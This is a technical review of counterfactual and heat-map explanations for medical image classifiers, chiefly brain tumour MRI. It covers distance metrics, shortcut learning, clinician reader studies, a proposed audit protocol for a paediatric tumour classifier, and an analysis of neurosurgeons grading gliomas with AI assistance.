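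The collected values depend on the quality of the explanations they come from. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) compared ReX's explanations with a radiologist's tumour outlines on the same brain data, using the Dice coefficient, $2|X\cap Y|/(|X|+|Y|)$, which is 1 when two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. ReX averaged 0.42, and the common heat-map method Grad-CAM averaged 0.33. ReX could hardly reach 1, because a minimal set of pixels should be smaller than the tumour, but an average this low could also mean that some of the pixels it selects lie outside the tumour.

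### Four measures of distance

Kelly and colleagues measured how far each counterfactual was from the original in four ways:

- L1 adds up the absolute differences between matching pixels, $\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|$.
- L2 squares the differences first, $\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)^2}$.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images. Identical images score 1, so the distance is 1 − SSIM.
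- LPIPS, the measure in the TACE table, runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses.

L1 and L2 can give different distances for the same edit. If 100 pixels each change by 1, L1 is 100 and L2 is 10. If one pixel changes by 100, both are 100. For the same L1, L2 therefore penalises a strong change in one spot, which a radiologist would notice, more than a faint change across the whole scan, which a radiologist would miss.

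SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by a comparison of contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches.

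LPIPS agrees better with people's judgements of similarity, but its network was trained on everyday photographs. Its agreement with people about photographs is weak evidence that it would match a radiologist's comparison of two FLAIR images. Kelly and colleagues left LPIPS out of their search because it is itself a black box, and used it only to judge the results.

### The comparison on 560 brain images

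The brain data consisted of 3,929 slices from 110 patients with low-grade glioma at five US institutions. Each image combined FLAIR with scans taken before and after contrast. The classifier was an existing network from *Challenges in Explaining Brain Tumor Detection* (Legastelois, Rafferty and colleagues, 2023), with 80% of the patients used for training and 20% for testing. Kelly and colleagues took 560 images that the classifier labelled negative. They included tumours it had missed because a clinician using the tool wouldn't know which negative labels were wrong.

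The full dataset has about 2,560 slices without a tumour, so the 560 images must be a subset, most likely from the held-out fifth. If so, they come from about 22 patients. Neighbouring slices from one patient look much alike, so these images provide less evidence than 560 independent ones would.

A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a distance limit $t$:

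$$\text{success}(x,x',t)=\mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal N(x)\neq\mathcal N(x')\ \wedge\ d(x,x')<t\big]$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the classifier, $d$ the distance measure, and $\mathbb I$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The version of the method that uses complete explanations succeeded on 85% of the images at limits of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for SSIM distance.

Neither limit is strict. In 165 scans that Asare measured from another collection, the tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average. An edit that destroyed all similarity in an area of that size and changed nothing else would have an SSIM distance of only about 0.016, so a limit of 0.2 allows an edit twelve times as large. The LPIPS limit is close to OCTET's average of 0.26 in the TACE experiment, where OCTET was criticised for changing too much. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, and many of the successful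 edits may have been far smaller than the limits allowed.

The competing methods did worse on these distance measures. Kelly and colleagues trained a GAN called GANterfactual and a diffusion model called MoPaDi on the same data. MoPaDi's counterfactuals changed the label but were much further from the originals, and some looked like a different sample. GANterfactual also changed most labels, but every one of its brain images was further from its original, by both L1 and L2, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. Separate user studies have tested both methods on other kinds of image.

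The GAN's outputs also resembled one another. Kelly and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images before and after alteration. With their own method, the spread of distances stayed about the same. With the GAN, the distances shrank sharply, meaning it had turned different patients' scans into nearly the same picture. Such a picture may produce the intended classification every time, but it can't explain anything about an individual patient. MoPaDi had the opposite problem on brain scans, where its outputs differed from one another more than the originals did.

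Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The two generative methods, GANterfactual and MoPaDi, were developed for chest X-rays and tissue slides, and both ran on the default settings of their published code. They were trained on roughly 88 patients, whereas Huang and colleagues had more than 21,000 scans. The success measure also favours images that stay close to the original, and the generator-free search enforces this closeness at every step. On a second dataset, of skin lesions, the search succeeded on 67% of images at limits of 0.48 for LPIPS and 0.21 for SSIM distance. At looser limits, both generative methods had higher success rates than the search, as did a crude method that pastes in the explanation from the nearest positive image.

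But the small amount of data is also an argument for the generator-free method. Researchers will never have 21,000 scans of a rare tumour, so a method that needs that many is of little use for tumours such as the 11 ependymomas in the childhood study.

### Whether an altered image should look real

Supporters of realistic images argue that radiologists can assess them. A radiologist shown a plausible meningioma can tell immediately whether it has the right margin and is where meningiomas grow, whereas a patch of shifted grey values has no such features to judge. Realistic images also more closely resemble the classifier's training scans. If a network was trained only on real scans, its output on a scan with an artificial patch may be a poor guide to how it classifies patients' scans.

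This position would be weaker if much of the visible change turned out to be unnecessary, which researchers can test by restoring parts of the original scan, as in the FLAIR example above. It would also be weaker if a generator produced much the same tumour for classifiers that work in different ways, including one with scrambled weights, because the picture would then come from the generator. The near-identical GAN outputs for both the brain scans and the skin lesions are a warning sign of this, and MoPaDi showed a similar trend on the skin lesions.

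Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit of a classifier doesn't need realistic images, and that realism may even get in the way, since the aim is to find where the classifier departs from medical criteria. Suppose a classifier responds to any bright spot. A generator trained on real gliomas will add a bright spot along with swelling and a displaced ventricle, because those usually occur together. A doctor who sees the result may conclude that the classifier recognises gliomas. If a small, implausible patch is enough to make the classifier output "tumour", the doctor learns that it responds to much less than a glioma.

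Tiny, meaningless changes can flip the label from almost any image classifier, including accurate ones, so failing this test doesn't identify a bad classifier. Limiting the search to brightness values that already count as evidence is meant to help, but Kelly and colleagues didn't report the obvious control of repeating the edits with values from healthy tissue. If those flipped the label just as often, using tumour values would make no difference. The edits should also predict real mistakes, so the scans that need only a tiny change to flip should be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

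Blake and colleagues found that a classifier from the same source as this one, trained on the same glioma data and apparently using the same network, treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. Checking whether Kelly and colleagues' edits exposed this fault would have been an even more direct test, but they report success rates and distances instead.

No clinicians took part in these experiments, so neither position has been tested with the people it is meant to serve. *TACE* calls its counterfactuals "particularly beneficial for clinicians" based only on image measures. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their images useful.

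### Brain MRI classifiers that relied on the wrong content

The eyeball case shows that a good accuracy score can fail to reveal such a fault. The classifier was about 91% accurate on test data and missed 118 of 1,370 tumour slices. But using ReX, Blake and colleagues found that the eyes alone were sometimes enough for it to classify a slice as showing a tumour, a mistake no radiologist would make. They suggest that the sharp edges of an eyeball resemble those of a tumour, but they don't say how often the mistake occurred.

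*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy in classifying tumours with no information about the tumours themselves. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists' choice of which slice of each brain to include. For instance, different tumours tend to occur at different heights in the head, so the choice of slice can reveal the diagnosis. According to the paper, no other study that used the dataset had mentioned this bias. A counterfactual that alters only the tumour could not reveal it.

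Asare's audit tested for the same kind of problem by removing parts of the image. With the brain blacked out, simple models built on the features of three pretrained networks sorted images into four classes from the background alone with 84% to 89% accuracy, close to the 92% to 94% they reached on whole images.

By contrast, networks that Asare trained fully on the collection lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when the background was blacked out. Blacking out the brain reduced their accuracy to between 26% and 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The second result is harder to interpret, because scans with the brain blacked out are unlike anything in the training data. But the small loss without the background is good evidence that these networks mostly used the brain. They could still have been recognising the source of each scan, because scans from different sources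 also differ inside the brain.

The heat maps were misleading about what the same networks relied on, and changing the image and rerunning the classifier gave a clearer answer. For three of the six networks, at least a third of the heat map's weight fell in the outer tenth of the image, which suggests that they relied heavily on the border, yet removing the background hardly affected them. On scans with an expert's tumour outline, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of cases.

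Some shortcuts come from the software that prepares the scans. In Alzheimer's research, programs routinely remove the skull from the image before classification. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* found that this leads the network to rely on the volume and outline of the brain. Shrinkage is a real sign of the disease, but a user might well believe that the network was relying on the tissue itself. The researchers also trained networks on scans reduced to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue. These networks performed about as well as the others, and their heat maps highlighted similar features. *An unexpected confounder* reports that networks also use brain shape when classifying scans from different databases, even when the shape has no clinical relevance. It proposes warping all the brains to a common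 outline first.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and tissue slides

Outside the brain, the strongest evidence for realistic counterfactuals comes from chest X-rays. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) examined classifiers trained on data in which the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken) was correlated with fluid around the lungs. Generating the same patient's X-ray from the other view can reveal that a classifier is using the view, since the diagnosis shouldn't change. A test set with the same bias can't reveal this, because the shortcut gives the right answer there too. Under the strongest bias, the diagnosis changed at a rate of 0.593, which fell to 0.115 after the researchers added such counterfactuals to the training data.

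This is a good argument for generators, because the generator-free search cannot turn one view into another by shifting pixel values in a rectangle. But the test only works when somebody already suspects that the view matters. The researchers concede that their method rests on strong causal assumptions that real data probably violate. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, adds that an earlier editing method of this kind produced hallucinated content and that radiologists had not evaluated it.

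Altering images with real tissue avoids invented content. HIPPO, the method in *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers*, adds or removes patches in microscope slides and reruns the classifier. Tests on models that detect the spread of breast cancer showed that the models may overlook small tumours and that tumour-free tissue can mislead them. The models' attention maps, which researchers often use as explanations, frequently highlighted regions that had no direct effect on the prediction. This approach would be harder in MRI because a tumour pushes the surrounding brain aside and a patch from one patient's scan won't match the brightness of another's.

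## Clinicians inspecting and rating counterfactuals

A few studies have shown people altered images or measurements. Some asked whether an explanation seemed useful, while others asked which image was fake, what had changed, or what the classifier would output. The answers vary widely in strength as evidence. Only two of the studies used brain MRI, and neither tested a classifier that identifies tumour types.

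### Scores for usefulness

The highest ratings come from three neuroradiologists who tried the glioma tool in *CausalX-Net* (Prakash, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The tool is a segmentation network, so it labels every point in the scan as dead tissue, swelling, enhancing tumour or background rather than naming a tumour type. After working through 30 cases from a public collection of glioma scans, the radiologists scored its explanations and those of the heat-map method Grad-CAM from 1 to 5.

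| Question | Grad-CAM | CausalX-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Clinical actionability | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Confidence in drawing the tumour's margin | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Overall usefulness | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The radiologists scored a "causal effect map", which is closer to a heat map than to an altered scan. It colours each point by how much the probability of, say, enhancing tumour drops when the software changes one input. The radiologists commented that the counterfactual overlays clarified which regions drove the output, but the overlays have no scores of their own. The paper doesn't mention hiding from them which map came from the researchers' own method. Three whole-number scores can't average 4.8, so the means probably pool several questions or cases from each radiologist.

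The same radiologists also outlined the tumours, and these outlines are better evidence than a score. With the maps, their outlines overlapped more with the reference (a Dice coefficient of 0.86, against 0.79 without) and differed less from one another (2.9 mm against 4.1 mm). However, the network learned to reproduce this kind of reference outline, and its maps follow the enhancing tumour closely, so the radiologists may have just traced them. A control group given the network's plain outline and no explanation would have settled this.

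### Removing a sequence and altering a tumour

Prakash and colleagues also made their counterfactuals differently from those discussed so far, by setting the entire contrast-enhanced T1 image to zero and running the network again. In 25 of the 30 cases, the enhancing tumour disappeared from the output. They infer that these regions probably contain living tumour and suggest using them to plan extra radiation.

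Blanking a sequence measures how much the network depends on that input. Jin and colleagues measured this dependence to find out which sequences mattered to their glioma model. Altering a tumour shows how the patient's disease would have to look for the output to change, whereas no patient has a blank sequence. Prakash and colleagues describe blanking as simulating the absence of a contrast agent, but a patient who received none would still have a T1 image with a visible brain in it. Here the software has rescaled every image so that zero is the brain's average brightness, so the network receives a flat grey block.

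The result was also nearly certain in advance, because radiologists define enhancing tumour by its brightness on contrast-enhanced T1 and the researchers designed the network to link that sequence to that tissue class. A counterfactual of the tumour would have kept the sequence and replaced the bright rim with tissue that takes up no contrast agent.

A second result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the first. When the researchers tested the network without contrast-enhanced T1, the average overlap for enhancing tumour fell only from 87.9% to 82.6%. If the enhancing tumour had vanished in 25 of 30 cases, the overlap in those cases would have been zero and the average could not have exceeded 17%. One possible reason is that a separate causal branch of the network produces the counterfactuals. If that branch behaves differently from the part that draws the outlines, the explanation the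 radiologists rated highly does not explain the outlines.

### One radiologist's approval of a DiCE explanation

Bibi, Curran and colleagues, in *Multi-Level Explainability in Radiomic-based Classification of Multiple Sclerosis and Ischemic Lesions*, used DiCE, the library from the childhood tumour study. Their 2025 paper concerns small bright spots in the brain's white matter, which both multiple sclerosis and stroke can cause. A random forest trained on 20 radiomic features was 91% accurate on held-out cases. For a lesion that it labelled multiple sclerosis, DiCE found that the label would change to stroke if two features changed:

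- The lesion's mean brightness would have to fall from 97.45 to 31.60, on a scale from 0 to 255.
- A texture feature, small area high grey level emphasis, would have to rise from 0.14 to 33.46.

Bibi and colleagues sent the results to a practising radiologist, who called the explanations "very helpful" and said the analysis made sense. They report no scores. The radiologist reviewed four kinds of explanation together (two feature rankings, the counterfactuals, and summaries written by the language model GPT-4o), so it is unclear whether the praise applies to the counterfactuals.

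In the counterfactual, the lesion becomes three times darker to be classified as a stroke. Yet the paper's worked example of a stroke lesion has a mean brightness of 169.25, and the GPT-4o summary beside it lists high brightness among the classic features of a stroke. A random forest can produce both results, because it may treat brightness differently depending on the other features. But Bibi and colleagues write that the counterfactual's changes fit known patterns of stroke, and the radiologist's reported comments don't mention the conflict. The brightness may also have more to do with scanners than with disease, since all the multiple sclerosis scans came from one public collection and all the stroke scans from another.

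Bibi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may not correspond to anything visible and that more experts need to review the method.

### Spotting the generated image

Raters are less likely to be swayed by a wish to be agreeable when a question has a right answer. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers three images of the back of the eye for up to 20 seconds and asked them to pick out the generated one. Two were real photographs, and the third was a counterfactual made by a diffusion model that either added or removed signs of diabetic eye disease.

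The ophthalmologists were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), and guessing would give 33%. They caught 90.4% of the counterfactuals from an older method, which changes the image by following the classifier's gradients and uses no generator.

The result did not carry over to optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists beat chance for every type of disease, and they did best with diseased scans that the model had made healthy, picking out 66.7% of them. The model had filled the cavities in the tissue with the right texture but had not returned the layers to their normal thickness. Brain MRI probably has more in common with OCT than with the photographs, because a convincing scan without the tumour would also have to show the displaced ventricles and folds back in their normal positions.

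Ilanchezian and colleagues then came closer to testing clinical meaning by having five ophthalmologists grade 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals, in mixed order, for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer. The ophthalmologists gave the expected answer for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals, so the added or removed lesions mostly had the intended effect on their grading.

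The choice of images and the small size of the study weaken this result. The researchers used only counterfactuals that more than five people had already mistaken for real, and the interval for the odds ratio (0.41 to 1.65) is compatible with an accuracy on counterfactuals of about 64% to 88%. Some participants in both tests also co-wrote the paper.

Neither test provides much information about the classifier, since a specialist can recognise a generated lesion as disease even if something else in the image changed the classifier's output.

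### Naming what changed

Researchers can learn more by asking specialists to write down the differences between two images and comparing their answers with the features the classifier should be using. They have done this with microscope slides and photographs of skin.

The slide study is *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* by Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026). They developed MoPaDi, the diffusion method whose counterfactuals strayed far from the originals when Kelly and colleagues tried it on brain scans. Three pathologists looked at short series of images that ran from an original tissue image to its counterfactual, and ticked features on a prepared list for the first and last image in each series. The largest set, of 52 series, was for a classifier of microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair fault that occurs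 in some bowel cancers.

The ticked features matched textbook descriptions. When the images were altered towards the fault, the orderly glands disappeared and the tissue became more solid and richer in mucus. In a smaller set of 32 lung cancer series, the typical signs of one cancer type were replaced by those of the other, though some altered images kept features of the original type.

The design made such agreement likely. The pathologists always knew which image was the original, and the series ran in one direction. The researchers counted a feature as present if at least one of the three pathologists ticked it. If each wrongly ticked a feature 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 27% of the time. The study does calculate agreement on each feature, as a kappa value averaged over pairs of raters. For the breast cancer classifier, two raters only summarised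 what they saw. Both noted darker nuclei in five of eight examples in one direction, and both noted cellular abnormality in four.

The pathologists' checklist was also limited to features of the tissue, so it could not have revealed any influence from the stain. Žigutytė and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals had also changed colour, as slides do when different hospitals stain them, and calculated the effects of tissue structure and stain separately. For changes towards the DNA-repair fault, tissue structure accounted for a median of 7.4 points of the 8.9-point rise in the classifier's raw score, and the stain for 1.1, so the stain had only a minor influence here.

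The skin study handled all of this better. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps. The journal version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The procedure had several steps:

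1. For each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, so any trace that the generator leaves on every image would appear in both.
2. The researchers dropped pairs in which the labels were wrong or either of two dermatologists saw artefacts. This left 192 photographs, each with a pair of images for each of the five classifiers.
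3. Two dermatologists, working separately, said which image looked more like a melanoma. The software shuffled the order of the pairs and the side on which each image appeared, and did not show which classifier a pair belonged to.
4. They then described every difference and its direction. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed free text. The researchers grouped these answers into a list for the remaining pairs, with free text still available.

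Darker pigment in the mole, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma, was the most common difference for all five classifiers. But the dermatologists recorded many differences that no diagnostic guideline mentions, including hair, skin texture, and brown spots on the surrounding skin. For one classifier, a pinker background appeared in 42% of pairs from one set of photographs, a difference that a list of melanoma signs drawn up in advance would not have included.

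DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs and rerunning the classifiers. Pinker images received more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is the only study in this group that checked whether a feature the raters had named changed the classifier's output.

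DeGrave and colleagues calculated kappa between each dermatologist and each classifier on which image looked more malignant. Kappa was generally positive, but one classifier had negative values on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, a type of image it had never trained on. On those images, it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance would predict. DeGrave and colleagues pooled the two dermatologists' notes on individual features and did not report how often the two agreed with each other.

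### Predicting the classifier's output

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested *GANterfactual*, the other method that did badly on Kelly and colleagues' distance measures. They recruited 118 participants online, only eight of whom had any experience in healthcare. Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays and tried to predict whether a classifier had labelled each one as pneumonia. One group could use a slider to turn each X-ray gradually into its counterfactual. The other two groups had heat maps from the methods LIME and LRP.

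The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's output much better than either heat-map group, by about 1.5 standard deviations in both comparisons, and was more satisfied with the explanations. But a counterfactual partly gives away the answer to this task. It alters the image towards the label that the classifier did not choose, so if the lungs grow cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. In a separate check, GANterfactual's images changed the label about 95% of the time, so participants could almost always predict the output this way without understanding how the classifier works in general.

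Participants' written descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Mertes and colleagues asked them what the AI pays attention to and gave each person up to two points for mentioning cloudiness in sick lungs and clearness in healthy ones. The two scorers disagreed on only 21 of 236 answers. The counterfactual group again did better, scoring 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group.

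The results on trust are more worrying. The counterfactual group trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, by 0.58 standard deviations (the difference from LIME was not significant). The researchers had chosen six X-rays that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong. Participants saw the classifier's decisions but not the patients' actual diagnoses, so they could not have based their extra trust on its accuracy.

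*MiMICRI* (2024) gave two heart specialists a more open-ended task. Its software lets a doctor replace one structure in a heart image, such as a chamber, with the same structure from another image and see how the classifier's output changes. The specialists could reason about the model in anatomical terms, but they doubted that some of the combined hearts were clinically plausible. Because the study had only two participants and no right answers to score, it shows how doctors might use such a tool but provides little evidence of how well they would do with it.

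### Why approval can reward plausibility

Clinicians can judge whether a change looks like disease, but they can't see whether that change is what altered the classifier's prediction. A generator that has learned what the disease looks like will therefore get good ratings whatever the classifier does.

DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this with a red dot. They trained a melanoma classifier on photographs without dots, so it was unlikely to depend on one, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma photograph used to train the generator. With a standard design, the generator altered the dot when it changed an image's label, and anyone inspecting the original and altered images would have concluded that the classifier used the dot. This happened because one component compared each generated image only with real images of its target class, which encouraged the generator to copy everything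 typical of that class. After the researchers changed that component to compare against all real images, the generator no longer altered the dot.

In a tumour scan, the equivalent of the dot could be swelling that a generator adds around a glioma, which a radiologist would approve of. The same effect may partly explain the bowel cancer result from Žigutytė and colleagues. Their classifier was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on patients from another collection, yet its counterfactuals showed the recognised signs of the DNA-repair fault. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat the counterfactuals as a way to audit the classifier, not as findings about the disease.

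Blinding helps because a rater who knows that an image was meant to become an ependymoma will look for signs of one. A fixed checklist makes answers comparable across raters and cases, and it records when an expected sign did not change, which free comments rarely do. It shares the weakness seen in the pathology study, so it also needs space for raters to record unexpected changes.

None of these studies included unaltered control pairs in the naming task, so their percentages lack a baseline for how often raters report a change when there is none.

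Several raters make it possible to separate what is visible in the images from one person's habits. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading for this, especially when a sign is rare. Suppose two radiologists each report growth into the spinal canal in 10 of 100 pairs, but only three of those pairs are the same. They agree on 86 pairs, the three plus the 83 in which neither reported it. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

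$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.86-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two people would reach if each ticked 10% of pairs at random. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so 0.22 is poor. If a sign counted whenever anyone reported it, it would appear in 17% of pairs.

### A protocol for a tumour MRI classifier

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the skin audit as readily applicable to radiology, but none of the studies above tried it on tumour MRI. The audit could work as follows for an image classifier that separates medulloblastoma from ependymoma, using suggested numbers.

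The proposed study would use scans that were not used to develop the classifier, from 60 children, 30 with each tumour, and would include some that it misclassifies. For each child, the researchers would generate one version that the classifier labels medulloblastoma and one that it labels ependymoma, altering all the MRI sequences it uses. They would then run the finished images through the classifier again and report how many pairs fail to get the intended labels, and for which tumour.

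As controls, the study should include 15 pairs that show the same unaltered scan twice, to measure how often raters imagine a difference. It should also include 30 pairs generated in the same way for a copy of the classifier with scrambled weights. Any sign that raters name as often in these pairs as in the original classifier's pairs probably comes from the generator. Repeating 15 of the original classifier's pairs later shows whether raters agree with themselves.

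At least three neuroradiologists who did not work on the classifier should rate the image pairs. They should work separately, without knowing the child's diagnosis or which pairs are controls. The pairs should appear in random order, with the left and right images swapped at random.

**Questions.** The raters first say which image looks more like a medulloblastoma. They then describe the differences in free text for about 30 pairs. The researchers turn these descriptions into a checklist, which should also include signs with published evidence, such as those Han and colleagues measured in children with these two tumours, and some items that should not matter.

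| Item | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Water movement in the solid tumour | Freer on the left, freer on the right, or no difference |
| Shape | Width and height, measured on both images |
| Growth down into the spinal canal | Left, right, both or neither |
| Sea anemone pattern of enhancement | Left, right, both or neither |
| Bleeding in the tumour | Left, right, both or neither |
| Swelling around the tumour | More on the left, more on the right, or no difference |
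| Brightness, sharpness or cropping of the whole image | Any difference, and on which sequence |
| Anything else | Free text |

For each difference, the rater also marks the sequence on which it is visible. The neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues surveyed objected to explanations that marked the right place on the wrong sequence, and recording the sequence makes it possible to detect the same mistake in counterfactuals. Raters must be able to answer "no visible difference", since a classifier may respond to a change too faint to see.

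The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs of photographs. MRI scans with several sequences take longer. At five minutes a pair, the 120 pairs would take each radiologist ten hours, spread over several sessions.

For each sign, analysts would subtract the rate in the scrambled-weight pairs from the rate in the real ones, and report kappa between raters. If radiologists report a change in swelling in 24 of the 60 real pairs (40%) and 10 of the 30 scrambled ones (33%), the difference is 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21, so there is no good reason to think the classifier uses swelling. If they report a change in water movement in 45 real pairs (75%) and 6 scrambled ones (20%), the difference is 55 points, and the classifier very probably uses water movement.

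To confirm that a named sign affects the classifier, researchers can change only that sign and rerun the classifier, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. Water movement is a good candidate because the software can restore the child's original diffusion-weighted and ADC images while leaving every other sequence altered. Shape is harder to isolate, but researchers can check whether the classifier's score rises with the tumour's width-to-height ratio among real children with the same diagnosis.

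If radiologists are asked for the medulloblastoma in the opening question and usually choose the image the classifier labels ependymoma, the developers have a problem to fix before they ask anyone whether the explanations are useful. A similar reversal happened with one of the skin classifiers on an unfamiliar type of image.

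## Neurosurgeons grading gliomas with and without AI explanations

The fourth test of clinical meaning is whether an explanation improves decisions, and no reader study of tumour MRI seems to have applied it to counterfactuals yet. The closest is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), a Canadian experiment that tested heat maps. It can't show whether a counterfactual would have helped, but it measured the effect of the AI's answer separately from the effect of the explanation. The researchers also asked the surgeons what the explanations lacked, and counterfactuals are meant to provide several of the things they asked for.

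### Three answers for each scan

The 35 participants were 12 attending (fully qualified) surgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents, all in neurosurgery. Each read up to 25 brain MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a grade II or III glioma. Eighteen of the 25 were glioblastomas.

The AI was a neural network trained on 239 scans from BraTS 2020, a public collection of gliomas from 19 institutions. It graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly, or 88%. The surgeons saw its performance figures before they started. For each scan, the survey then went through the same steps:

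1. The surgeon graded the tumour alone.
2. The AI's grade appeared, and the surgeon graded the tumour again.
3. The survey asked whether the surgeon wanted an explanation, and then showed the heat map.
4. The surgeon gave a final grade and scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement.

### Choosing a heat map for faithfulness

Jin and colleagues chose among 16 heat-map methods by testing how faithful each one was to the network. They deleted parts of each scan in the order that the heat map ranked them, most important first, and recorded how the network's accuracy changed. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should collapse early. They then repeated this with parts deleted in random order and compared the areas under the two accuracy curves:

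$$\Delta\text{AUPC}=\text{AUPC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AUPC}_{\text{heat map}}$$

For example, if accuracy averaged 0.80 over the random deletions and 0.47 over the ranked ones, the score would be 0.33. The most faithful of the 16 methods, SmoothGrad, scored 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its maps could still mislead.

SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the scan $x$, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each, and averages the gradients of the network's output $f$:

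$$g(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

The gradient measures how much the output would change if a point became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad is therefore loosely related to the counterfactual search, which keeps altering the points until the label changes. However, the surgeons saw only the heat map that SmoothGrad produced.

### Where the improvement came from

On average, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's grade (p = 0.002). Adding the heat map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Neither AI-assisted result was significantly better than the 88% the AI achieved alone.

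These averages count every participant equally, including four who gave up after two or three scans and got all of them right with the AI's help. For the 29 surgeons who read all 25 scans, the averages are 82.2%, 85.8% and 86.3%, so the AI's grade helped somewhat less than the headline figures suggest.

The surgeons' first answer differed from the AI's in 144 of 759 cases. After seeing the AI's grade, they changed 44 answers, always to agree with the AI, and 36 of these changes were right. Jin and colleagues conclude that the surgeons improved mainly by becoming more like the AI. But in these disagreements, the surgeons accepted the AI's answer more often when it was right (36 of 94 cases, or 38%) than when it was wrong (8 of 50, or 16%). So they already had some sense of when to believe the AI, which a useful explanation should have improved.

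The heat map led to only 13 further changes, 9 right and 4 wrong. Residents and fellows made all four wrong changes. The attending surgeons changed four answers, all correctly, but these numbers are too small to attribute the difference to experience.

In their review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) note that 31% of the changes prompted by the heat maps were wrong. With only 13 changes, the 95% interval is 9% to 61%, so the heat maps may have been no worse a guide than the AI's grade, where 18% of the changes were wrong. They also list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the benefits of explanations, although 5.2 of the 6 points came before the surgeons saw an explanation.

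The table splits the answers by whether the AI was right. The last two rows exclude one scan because its label is in doubt, as explained below.

| Answers | Surgeon alone | With the AI's grade | With the heat map as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 759 | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 670 on scans that the AI graded correctly | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| 60 on two scans that the AI clearly got wrong | 83.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% |

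In the two cases that the AI clearly got wrong, seeing its grade led neurosurgeons to change 8 of 50 correct answers to wrong ones. The heat maps produced a net gain of one correct answer.

The heat maps also did little where a good explanation should make the most difference, when the AI was right and the surgeons doubted it. Of the 31 surgeons, 6 graded one glioblastoma correctly alone, 11 after seeing the AI's grade and 13 after seeing the heat map. This scan and two others account for 40 of the 54 final answers that were wrong although the AI was right. On those three scans, the heat maps reduced the number of wrong answers only from 43 to 40.

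### Sensible-looking maps and correct predictions

The surgeons rated the heat maps 6.12 out of 10 on average. The table shows six of the 25 scans, including the four with the lowest-rated maps.

| Tumour | AI's grade | Surgeons right alone | Surgeons who asked for an explanation | Map rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade II/III | Right | 87% | 38% | 3.13 |
| Glioblastoma | Right | 19% | 77% | 3.90 |
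| Glioblastoma | Wrong | 83% | 59% | 4.13 |
| Glioblastoma | Wrong | 83% | 66% | 5.07 |
| Grade II/III, label in doubt | Wrong by the label | 0% | 17% | 6.65 |
| Glioblastoma | Right | 97% | 23% | 7.27 |

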